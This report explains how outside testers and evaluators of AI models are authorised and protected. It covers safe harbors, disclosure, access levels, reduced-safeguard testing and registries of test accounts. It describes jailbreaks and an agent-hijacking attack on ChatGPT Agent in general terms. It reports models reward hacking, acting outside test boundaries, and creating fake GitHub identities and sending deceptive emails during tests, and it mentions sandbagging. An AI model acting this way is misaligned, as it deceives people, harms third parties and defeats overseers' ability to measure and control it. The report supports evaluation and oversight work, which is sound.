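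The main advance is a broader definition of protected research. HackerOne's older framework, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor of 2022, protects people who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability". In the new text, HackerOne extends this to any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" of an AI system. A chatbot that explains how to attack an electrical grid has produced an unintended outcome even if nobody has broken into anything, so the new wording should cover a test like GAO's. The tester must still avoid harm and use the findings primarily to make the system safer. HackerOne says the definition may not cover conduct such as withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data or duplicating the model.

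Adopting the text does not widen a programme's scope, so if a company lists its website but not its chatbot, the chatbot stays off limits. The protection also applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. A shop with a chatbot on its website can authorise tests of its own service, but it probably cannot waive the rules of the developer whose model the chatbot uses. If a tester's requests set off that developer's filters, the developer may penalise the shop's account.

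The framework is mainly a legal safe harbor. HackerOne's summary of what adopters promise does not mention keeping accounts open. A waiver of the terms of service should remove one of the usual grounds for a ban, but moderators would still have to know that the waiver covered a particular account.

HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence among the company's customers, but it names no adopters of the AI safe harbor, which customers have to turn on separately. Researchers can tell whether a programme has adopted it from a badge on the programme's page. HackerOne recommends adoption, and once an administrator has switched the protection on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off.

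Pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted the programmes visible to one researcher's account in May and found that 171 of 590 (29%) had adopted the older Gold Standard, almost four years after its launch. Pwnkit did not release the underlying data, and some programmes may not have been visible to the account. The share with the AI version was probably smaller, because that version is newer and HackerOne turns on only the older one by default for new programmes.

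### What US law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against breaking into computers, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Serious violations can also be crimes. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could use the law against a researcher who accessed a model in an unintended way, though they accept that applying it to an adversarial prompt is legally complicated.

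In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research is close to the one in HackerOne's Gold Standard, and likewise covers only researchers who are looking for a security flaw. HackerOne pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy helped security researchers a great deal but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a developer could still sue.

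Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers had sought an exemption because the rule hindered their work, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for another to allow research into bias in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate intelligence committee urged the US Copyright Office to extend the existing exemption to AI safety research.

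The Copyright Office recommended against the new exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress did not grant it. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. This was partly right, because a company can still close a researcher's account even if the researcher has a complete defence under copyright law.

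A developer's promise not to sue has legal limits too, because it cannot prevent prosecution or lawsuits by anyone else. GitHub, which hosts software code, helps address the risk of third-party lawsuits in its bounty rules. It shares the substance of a report with an affected third party only after that party commits not to take legal action against the researcher, and it shares the researcher's name only with written permission. An AI developer whose flaw also affects its business customers could copy this arrangement with little difficulty.

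In some places it can be a crime to knowingly ask a model for certain images or video, even to test its safeguards, and no company can authorise that. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, provide their own safe harbors. They wrote their proposal with US law in mind, so researchers elsewhere would need to check how much a promise not to use the CFAA would protect them in their own country.

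### Reporting a flaw

Nearly all these promises depend on the researcher reporting what they find. A useful report gives the model and version, the date, the means of access, the exact prompts and answers, and any settings the researcher changed. It should also give the number of attempts and successes, because models do not answer the same way every time and a reported success could be one in two attempts or one in 2,000. Anthropic asked GAO for details that would let it repeat the tests, which suggests that a developer can do little with a summary.

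The tester should then find out where to send the report. Piao and colleagues found that many vendors ask for AI flaws through a different channel from ordinary security flaws, so a jailbreak sent to the security team may reach people who have to reject it. Twenty-one firms had no formal process but offered an address for reports. Cohere's 2024 policy required testers to immediately report any output that broke its rules. If a company provides no address, the tester will have to try its general security or press contacts and should keep a record of the attempt.

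The developer next needs time to fix the flaw. In ordinary security work, researchers usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, most often 90 days, and Longpre and colleagues adopt the same period for AI. It may suit AI less well. A developer can block a particular prompt quickly, but if the weakness lies in how the model learned to refuse, a repair may require more training and tests to check that the model has not become worse at something else. Tester and developer should therefore agree on what counts as a fix. A filter that blocks only the exact wording in the report probably should not count.

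When the period ends, the researcher can publish. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose flaws publicly and asks only to coordinate the timing, although it also asks them not to reveal a flaw to anyone without notifying the company. The researcher still has to decide how much to reveal. Longpre and colleagues report that AI researchers have no settled view on whether to publish findings, methods or prompts. Some cautiously share results only with close contacts, but then other researchers cannot check the work and the public may not hear of it. For the most dangerous flaws, a sensible compromise is to publish the failure rate and a general account of the method, and give the working prompts only to people who can fix the problem.

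### A flaw in several models

All of this is harder when the same trick works on several developers' models. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers found that invisible characters could mislead various commercial language systems. The researchers told the companies but got little response, and most had not fixed the problem at the time. None of the companies had much reason to be the first to fix it, since the flaw did not embarrass any one of them in particular.

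A tester in this position should send the same report to every affected developer on the same day, with one publication date. Otherwise a developer that learns early may announce its fix and reveal the flaw to attackers, who can use it on the others. But a single researcher may not know which models are affected, and testing them all could break several companies' rules. Some researchers have therefore called for standard reports and a relay that passes them along the supply chain. HackerOne says its AI safe harbor follows recommendations that include *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on third-party disclosure of flaws in general-purpose AI. But the safe harbor binds only the companies that adopt it, so a researcher who finds a flaw in five developers' models may have permission from only two of them.

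### Whether attackers would hide behind the promise

Developers' main worry about safe harbors is that attackers would use them. The worry is reasonable, since some attackers have already posed as testers.

The objection is weak when applied to the legal promise. The protection depends on what the tester did, which a court can examine afterwards. A fraudster who never reported a flaw and sold the results would fail the conditions, and the developer could sue as before. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends against blanket immunity and would require protected testers to show that they followed the rules. Also, few criminals seem likely to choose their targets based on which companies have promised not to bring a civil claim.

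The technical promise is harder to defend in this way, because judging the tester afterwards may come too late. If an attacker's account stays open for an extra week, the attacker gets another week of answers, and nobody can take back instructions for a weapon.

Longpre and colleagues sketch a system in which researchers register before they start, giving their names, institution, API key, research topic and timetable, and the sensitive subjects on which they expect to break the usage policy. When a filter flags an account, the developer looks for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, it checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the flagged requests match the registered plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor.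 The researcher can appeal, with a decision in about 30 days.

If universities or non-profits authorised the accounts, they would be responsible for any misuse under their API keys, so they would have a reason to be careful about whom they admit. They might be too careful, since a university lawyer may see more risk than benefit in a student's jailbreaking project.

This arrangement would stop most casual impostors, but it would also exclude some genuine researchers. The paper's main example of unfair suspension is an artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. He would probably have failed the check for a recognised research institution. The paper calls for a wide list of accepted organisations, including non-profits with a record of trusted research, but this would still exclude people who belong to no organisation. Registration also makes a test less of a surprise,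 at least to whoever keeps the register.

Safe harbors also leave a tester responsible for harm to others. Longpre and colleagues' draft does not protect research that violates people's privacy, damages systems or is already illegal. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns about a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of an audit. If a tester's phishing message reaches a real customer, the customer should still be able to bring a claim against someone.

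The replies justify a broad legal safe harbor and a narrower technical one. For most subjects, a developer could leave a registered tester's account open while it investigates. For the few subjects where one answer could do great harm, the developer's filters should keep blocking the requests. The developer should promise only to review a suspension quickly and restore the account if the test was genuine. That would leave the most dangerous tests to people with a negotiated agreement. Longpre and colleagues themselves say the trade-offs need more empirical study. A developer could help by trying such a scheme and publishing how often anyone abused it.

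### Models that anyone can download

Much of this changes when a developer publishes a model's weights, because researchers can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer doesn't see the prompts and has no account to close. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models were popular with outside researchers in early 2024. Tests of these open-weight models don't need a technical safe harbor, and nobody at the developer has to work out whether a strange request came from a tester.

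Researchers who download a model still face legal risk, because it comes with a licence. Under the terms of Llama 2, a user lost the right to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual-property litigation. Meta could also revoke access under its research policy at its discretion. Meta would find that hard to enforce against someone with a copy on their own machine, but a university might well stop the research if Meta sent it a letter. A developer of open-weight models can therefore help by stating that its licence permits safety tests.

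Open weights also make some tests better. The researcher can study the model's internal workings, which closed developers rarely reveal, and can repeat an experiment on the same version a year later. However, the results apply only to the model itself. A company that offers the same model through an app may add its own filters, account checks and instructions, which a test on a private computer will miss. To learn what customers get, the researcher has to test the hosted service, and needs permission from the company that runs it, which may not be the developer.

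Reporting a flaw is also less effective when a model's weights are open. A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once. With open weights, it can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot recall the copies they already have. Ninety days of confidentiality gives responsible businesses time to update, but does not stop an attacker from keeping the old version to exploit the flaw.

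## How an outside evaluator is authorised before a test

A developer that contracts an evaluator agrees to a particular test, so the evaluator does not have to rely on a general promise. Before the test begins, the developer vets the evaluator, and the two sides agree on the question they want to answer, the scope, the dates and the level of access. The developer then approves any reduction in its safeguards, issues credentials and names its contacts. It withdraws the access when the test ends.

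This sequence combines existing practice with proposals, since the industry has no shared standard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found that developers still decided on access case by case and that security expectations were inconsistent. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

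In an invented example, a non-profit with six staff wants to know whether a deployed model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The developer's filters block most such requests, so the non-profit would learn little about what the model can do from an ordinary account. It asks the developer for permission to run the test and for better access.

### Vetting the evaluator and naming the question

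The developer first has to decide whether the non-profit evaluator can do the work and keep what it learns safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, said in August 2025 that its members require assessors to have expertise in the risk they are testing and to show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive any. Hurel and colleagues also propose a mandatory review of the evaluator's security and screening of its staff.

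Large organisations will find these conditions easier to meet. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes named lists of staff who may see each kind of information, and code names for each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise. UK AISI also regularly has its own systems tested for weaknesses. A team of six could copy the lists and code names cheaply, but may not be able to afford regular security tests.

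Vetting should also cover conflicts of interest. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator working for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. OpenAI offers its assessors direct payment or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but not the incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, which METR has disclosed.

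The developer and the evaluator then write down the question the test should answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sorts most questions into three kinds. A capability test checks whether the model can break into the network. A safeguard test checks whether the filters would stop an attacker from using the model to break in. A comparison checks whether one model is better at breaking in than another under equal conditions.

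The type of test affects how the evaluator should set it up. This is especially true of the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. For a capability test, OpenAI recommends the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model. For a safeguard test, the evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

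OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that score was only a lower bound on the model's ability. If the non-profit could afford only the smaller budget, it should not conclude from a failed attack that the model was incapable of it.

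Scores can also be too high. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from "reward hacking", in which a model earns credit through a shortcut. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Evaluators and developers should therefore agree before the test on what counts as cheating, because afterwards each side may prefer the rule that gives the result it wanted.

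UK AISI uses "preregistration", in which its staff write and approve the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. This also saves time once access begins.

The playbook gives useful advice on measurement, but it does not cover vetting, credentials or withdrawal. It also comes from OpenAI, whose models the evaluators are testing. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool, because users are likely to work through it. That seems reasonable as long as evaluators can still use something better.

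Some questions do not require the outsider to run a test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes among checking a developer's own assessment, testing the model by independent methods, and lending the developer expertise it lacks. OpenAI similarly has outside laboratories run their own evaluations, reviewers examine its methods, and subject experts try out the model on tasks from their field. For its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI chose a review because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat its experiments in retraining the models for harm. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

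### Fixing the scope and dates

The written terms of a test are called its rules of engagement. They define the scope of the permission (the systems, methods and period it covers) and list forbidden actions, contacts, conditions for stopping and reporting duties. For the network test, the terms might name one version of the model and a simulated network of 20 machines, forbid any connection to the internet, and require the tester to stop if the model reaches a machine outside that network.

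The test environment should also enforce these limits. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models in two outside partners' cyber evaluations had acted outside the intended boundaries, partly because of how the tests were configured.

Dates are often the hardest term for an evaluator to negotiate. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run tests it has already built but has little time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. UK AISI estimated that its quickest automated tests took a few days, standard tests one to two weeks, and the most intensive several weeks.

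Developers have reasons to keep the evaluation period short. Long evaluations take up employees' time and may delay a release, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the results no longer describe what customers get. Delay is mostly not a concern once a model is deployed, but the evaluator then needs a promise that the same version will remain available until the test is over, even if the developer moves its customers to a newer one.

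### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has "black-box" access, which means sending requests and reading the answers without seeing the model's internal workings. This access goes well beyond that of an ordinary account. The evaluator can use versions from different stages of training, read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), switch filters on and off, and use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests. The developer also provides its standing instructions for the model, a list of the model's safeguards and some measurements of how well they work. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days.

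The non-profit could use AL1 to find out why an attack failed. If the ordinary model stops halfway but the helpful-only version finishes, the ordinary model stopped because of a refusal rather than a lack of skill. GAO's investigators could not make this comparison because they had only the public products.

AL2 adds "grey-box" access, a partial view of the model's workings. The evaluator can train a copy of the model further on its own data (fine-tuning), change how the model picks its words, and read the filters' responses. It can also see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. With these, it can study rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen.

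Suppose the model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only prompt the model and count its answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 has a probability of 0.0001. This calculation is less conclusive than it looks because it covers only one wording, and the model could express the same dangerous idea in many others.

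At AL3, the evaluator has more than 20 business days and "white-box" access to the model's full internal workings, including activations (the numbers that pass through the model during a request) and gradients (measures of how small changes would affect the output). The developer also shares details of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters act. The evaluator could look for internal signs that the model recognises a test and is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), which the model's answers alone might not reveal.

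| Level | What the evaluator gains | Example of what it could find out | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards | Whether a failed attack was a refusal or a lack of skill | Jailbreaks, leaked findings, access that outlasts the test |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter responses | How likely a rare dangerous answer is | Tampering with the model, harmful use |
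| AL3 | Full internal workings and detailed records | Whether the model is hiding a skill during a test | Theft of the weights, copying of the training method |

(Each level also includes the access and risks of the levels above it in the table. The risks are adapted from Hurel and colleagues, who rate types of access, so their match with the levels is approximate.)

Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today. They found that some companies had provided individual parts of it, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities. They found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes from models whose weights are public. They relied on published information, so they may have missed access that companies didn't disclose.

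Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but put the raw chain of thought and the developer's standing instructions at AL2. An agreement that specifies only "AL1 access" could therefore mean two things, so the non-profit should list each item it needs in the agreement.

### The security risks of deeper access

Deeper access makes a test more informative, but it also gives the evaluator, or anyone who breaks into the evaluator's systems, more to steal or misuse. Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk: model theft, reconstruction of the developer's methods, tampering with the model, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the test. They treat harmful use of the model as a possible result of these risks.

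Even letting someone ask the model ordinary questions carries some risk, because they could train a copy of it on the answers (distillation). Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk as medium for this type of access and high when someone can read the model's internals. They consider the ability to change those internals the most dangerous type of access overall.

This seems to conflict with the view of Charnock and colleagues that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, since AL2 includes fine-tuning, which changes a model. The risk depends largely on how the developer provides fine-tuning. If the non-profit fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, it cannot take the weights or alter the model that customers use. But it could still train the copy to stop refusing requests and use it for a real attack. The developer should therefore treat a fine-tuned copy much like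 a helpful-only model.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Their report includes few known cases in which an outside tester's access led to harm. In the closest case, from February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. This is a good argument against sending weights to evaluators, but a weaker one against letting them examine a model that stays on the developer's servers.

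### Testing with fewer safeguards

Reduced-safeguard access lets a trusted tester use the model with some of the developer's misuse filters switched off. Developers may also supply a helpful-only model or stop automatic bans. UK AISI says it needs both a helpful-only version and the version customers will get, because it has to learn what the model can do and how well the protections work.

The developer should approve switching off any protections separately from the test as a whole. By default, OpenAI gives assessors a model that is public or ready for release, and it provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it. The approval should say which protections the developer will switch off, for which accounts and until when. The non-profit might get the helpful-only model just for the simulated network, with the biological weapons filters still on, because it doesn't need answers about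 those weapons and someone who stole its password might want them.

Record-keeping can cause disagreement at this stage. Evaluators don't want developers to log their tests, since a developer that keeps the questions could train a model to do well on them. UK AISI asks for "non-logging guarantees", and OpenAI has offered some testers of GPT-5 zero data retention. But Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing the sessions to help prevent theft. If a tester uses a model with fewer safeguards and the developer keeps no logs, nobody at the company can see whether the tester is misusing it.

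The evaluator could keep the full record while the developer keeps only the times, accounts and amount of use. They could agree on when an incident entitles the developer to see the rest.

Both sides should also label the results with the model version tested and whether its filters were on. If a helpful-only model breaks into all 20 machines, that is evidence of its skill, but the filters might block a customer's first request.

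### Credentials, contacts and withdrawal

The developer can now issue credentials, which should be separate for each tester so that it can cut off one person without stopping the whole project. Hurel and colleagues recommend requiring several checks at login, including physical security keys, and granting only the access the task requires. They cite a 2025 case in which thieves stole a sales chatbot's access tokens and used them to take large volumes of data from companies that had installed the chatbot. An evaluator's credentials could be at least as attractive to thieves, particularly if they give access to a version of the model that never refuses.

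Each side then names people who can make decisions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint a dedicated liaison, as companies in other industries do for outside assessments. The non-profit also needs a contact for emergencies outside office hours, and the developer needs someone at the non-profit who can halt the test. Under the RUSI proposals, an evaluator that found a capability with dangerous uses would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours.

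The credentials should expire automatically when the test ends. The developer still has to look for forgotten accounts and confirm that the fine-tuned copies have been deleted, and the evaluator may have to destroy confidential data. Hurel and colleagues recommend termination checklists for these tasks. The checklists are useful because an unused account with reduced safeguards could remain open for months before anyone noticed.

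The developer may also want to withdraw access early, for instance after a security breach. The agreement should state which reasons would justify this and let the evaluator keep the results it already has. Otherwise, a developer could end a test just as it began to produce embarrassing findings.

### What the government institutes have agreed

UK AISI and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers, so the agreements do not prevent a developer from refusing a test or ending its participation. UK AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. In 2025 the US government gave CAISI a stronger focus on national security, including possible hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems.

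The institutes may test different things. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of company answers collected by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI says the US institute evaluated its o3 model for cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute's test areas included cyber and chemical capabilities. Both had access to early versions and final release candidates, which addresses the problem of a model changing during the test.

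The joint work in 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf, shows how such an agreement can lead to repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate lines of testing. CAISI looked for ordinary security flaws in the product, while UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse.

Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released product. They found two new flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and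 OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

UK AISI's work started in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the conversation monitors' chain of thought. It also switched off account bans for them. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after the testers attacked them, and the testers then attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the findings.

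UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, enforce its policies differently or retrain its filters. The testers also found ways to put harmful material into the system, or get it out, without triggering moderation. They might have missed these if they had tested the model alone, because they depended on how OpenAI had configured the product around it.

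Switching off bans made the work faster but left them untested. According to OpenAI, by the end, finding an attack that worked across many harmful requests took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of warnings. OpenAI infers that it would probably have noticed an ordinary attacker and banned the account before the attack was ready. This is plausible, and a later test with ordinary accounts and bans switched on could have checked whether moderators acted in time.

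This account comes mostly from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms the work led to concrete security improvements, and UK AISI says it works with developers to find and fix weaknesses. Both refer readers to the companies' own posts for details. The repair was still impressively fast, probably in large part because the testers already knew whom to tell.

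### Which terms are public

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research, but they must submit publications to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information includes their findings, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. One extract releases researchers from confidentiality for non-commercial publications based on a model that is already public. Under that wording, researchers would have more freedom to publish a test of a deployed model than one of a model still in development.

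OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, so another assessor's contract may differ. The extracts omit the full rules of engagement, the conditions for withdrawing access and the amounts paid. OpenAI's account of the government work describes what the testers did but does not include the text of the agreements. For example, OpenAI discloses that UK AISI had a helpful-only model, but not the grounds on which OpenAI could have withdrawn it.

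The Frontier Model Forum's report describes a range of practices across several member companies but does not identify which company follows which practice. It recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary. It also leaves the timing and depth of outside tests to the developer, so an evaluator cannot use it to demand access.

Much of the confidentiality is sensible, because login arrangements and the threshold at which a filter blocks a request do not need to be public. But developers could publish a standard agreement with the sensitive details removed. New evaluators would then know what to ask for, and readers of a test report could judge how much freedom the testers had.

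### What the law requires

The EU has some of the most detailed rules on outside evaluation, although much of the detail is in a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signatories agree to arrange independent outside evaluations of models that could cause large-scale harm, unless a model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

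The Code also covers models after their release. Signatories agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access, including to the chain of thought and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts in retaliation, as long as the evaluators follow conditions on matters such as user data, public safety and the disclosure of flaws. This resembles a combined legal and technical safe harbor, but it does not cover everyone with an account.

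The Code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access but does not define exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues think a signatory must provide at least AL1, and they match AL2 and AL3 to the Code's more demanding standards. They admit that others could read the Code differently. A developer may well argue for less access, and the non-profit would have difficulty proving it wrong.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a large-scale risk. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access can face a fine. The Commission therefore needs the developer's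 cooperation but not its consent, whereas UK AISI and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements.

California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which can help a developer check who an auditor is and would save time in vetting. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo audits from 2028, which gives them a reason to grant an auditor access.

The registry can record that a person may offer audits, but the developer still has to authorise each test by agreeing on the model, scope, dates and access. If the non-profit joined the California registry and then attacked a model without permission, its registration would not be a defence. The Illinois duty also does not specify how much hands-on testing a particular audit involves, since an auditor can check some safety claims by reading records and interviewing staff.

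### What a developer cannot permit

A developer can give permission only for what it controls. It can let the non-profit attack its model and filters, but it cannot authorise an attack on a cloud company's servers, somebody else's website or a member of the public. If the non-profit rents computers from a cloud company for its simulated network, it must also follow that company's rules.

These limits matter more for models that can act. The flaw CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent could have let an attacker impersonate a user on other websites. OpenAI could authorise an attack on its own agent, but demonstrating the impersonation on a real bank's website would also have required the bank's permission. Testers can avoid needing such permission by building a dummy website and giving the agent a dummy account. They should also block the agent's access to the open internet, because a model may not recognise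 which systems are permitted.

Authorisation for a security test can go badly wrong, as it did in Iowa in 2019. The state's court administration had hired a company called Coalfire to test the security of court buildings. One night in September, two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel and set off an alarm. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the two men showed them a letter of authorisation naming state officials who could confirm the job.

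The sheriff arrested the testers anyway. He argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no authority to let anyone break into it. The men spent the night in jail and faced burglary charges, which prosecutors later reduced to trespass and dropped in January 2020. State officials had also said they did not expect the test to include forced entry, so the testers disagreed with their own client about the scope as well as with the county about who could give permission.

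DeMercurio and Wynn had a client, a contract, a letter and people to call, which is more than many AI testers have, but they did not have the county's agreement. Before starting its test, the non-profit should list every system the model could reach, find out who owns each one, and either get the owner's written permission or disconnect the model from that system.

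## Registering the accounts, names and systems used in a test

A useful record of a test lists every system the model could reach and every test entity. A test entity is any account, credential, network address, domain, invented person or invented company that the tester uses. If a developer, a website owner or the police later come across one, they can use the record to find out whose it is and whom to call.

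### A sample record

The sample record below continues the example of the six-person non-profit and its network test. Such records seem to have no standard form, so the fields here are a proposal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 17, version 1, 14 December 2026 |
| Responsible organisation | Example Evaluation Trust; lead tester Jo Sample |
| Permission | Written agreement with the developer, 7 December 2026 |
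| Accounts | eval-01, eval-02 and eval-03 (API); eval-04 (ordinary paid account) |
| Credentials | One key per API account, ending 7Q2F, M81C and X4TD |
| Network addresses | Requests come from 203.0.113.20 to 203.0.113.23; the 20 target machines are 192.0.2.1 to 192.0.2.20 |
| Domain | freight.example, which works only inside the simulated network |
| Invented company | Example Freight, the target |
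| Invented person | Alex Placeholder, its warehouse manager |
| Model version | The developer's full version name, and which filters are on for each account |
| Permitted actions | Attacking the 20 target machines; sending messages to Alex Placeholder |
| Forbidden actions | Connecting to the open internet; contacting real people |
| Start and end | 09:00 on 4 January to 17:00 on 29 January 2027 (UTC) |
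| Emergency contact | Duty tester, +1 202 555 0142, day and night; back-up, +1 202 555 0143 |
| Entities added during the test | None yet |

The record shows only the last four characters of each key, because anyone who read a whole key could use it. For an unannounced test, the permission field would contain either the name of the developer's published general permission or "none".

### What the record is for

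The record's most urgent use is to tell a test from an attack. A reviewer should compare several fields, because a familiar account name proves little by itself. If eval-02 attacks 192.0.2.7 in the second week of January from a listed address, the activity fits the record. If the same account asks for a nerve agent recipe from an unknown address, the request doesn't fit, and someone may have stolen the key. The reviewer then has reason to act faster and can call the phone number in the record.

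A record also lets the developer leave tests out of its abuse reports and usage statistics. Tests hardly affect a total of millions of banned accounts, but they can distort the count for a rare category. Suppose a developer flags 50 accounts for planning physical attacks in one half-year and 45 in the next, and reports a fall of 10%. If 20 of the first group and 5 of the second belonged to evaluators, the real cases rose from 30 to 40, an increase of a third.

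Test conversations can contaminate training data too. A model trained on an evaluator's questions may learn the answers or what the evaluator's questions look like. The developer can remove those conversations before training if it has a list of the test accounts and dates.

The last use of the record is to trace what a test leaves behind. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes models that created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails during UK AISI's tests. UK AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the tests had left there and notify the users whom the agent had contacted. The models invented the identities during the tests, so a record written beforehand would not have listed them. The test software therefore needs to add new entities to the record as they appear. Searching for them afterwards can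 be slow. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that belonged to incidents of models acting outside their tests.

### What exists already

A developer can create test accounts and keep an allowlist, which exempts certain accounts or addresses from certain blocks. OpenAI presumably used something similar when it switched off bans for UK AISI's testers. Some bug bounty programmes ask testers to add an identifying line to their web requests. Public test sets often include a "canary", a unique string that helps developers find the material and remove it from training data. However, a canary in a live prompt could reveal the test to the model.

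All of these arrangements depend on one developer or on a tester's cooperation with it. There appears to be no shared registry where evaluators record their accounts and systems for several developers to check. California's registry covers auditors but does not list their tests. The closest proposal is the Disclosure Coordination Center described in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which would relay reports of flaws that testers have already found. A registry would need to record tests before they begin.

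International guidance has focused on measurement quality. In 2026 a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The outline in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping logs, but not registering the accounts, names and systems used in a test.

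### The Volkswagen problem

A serious disadvantage of registration is that a developer able to identify test traffic can treat it differently. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The cars ran their emissions controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

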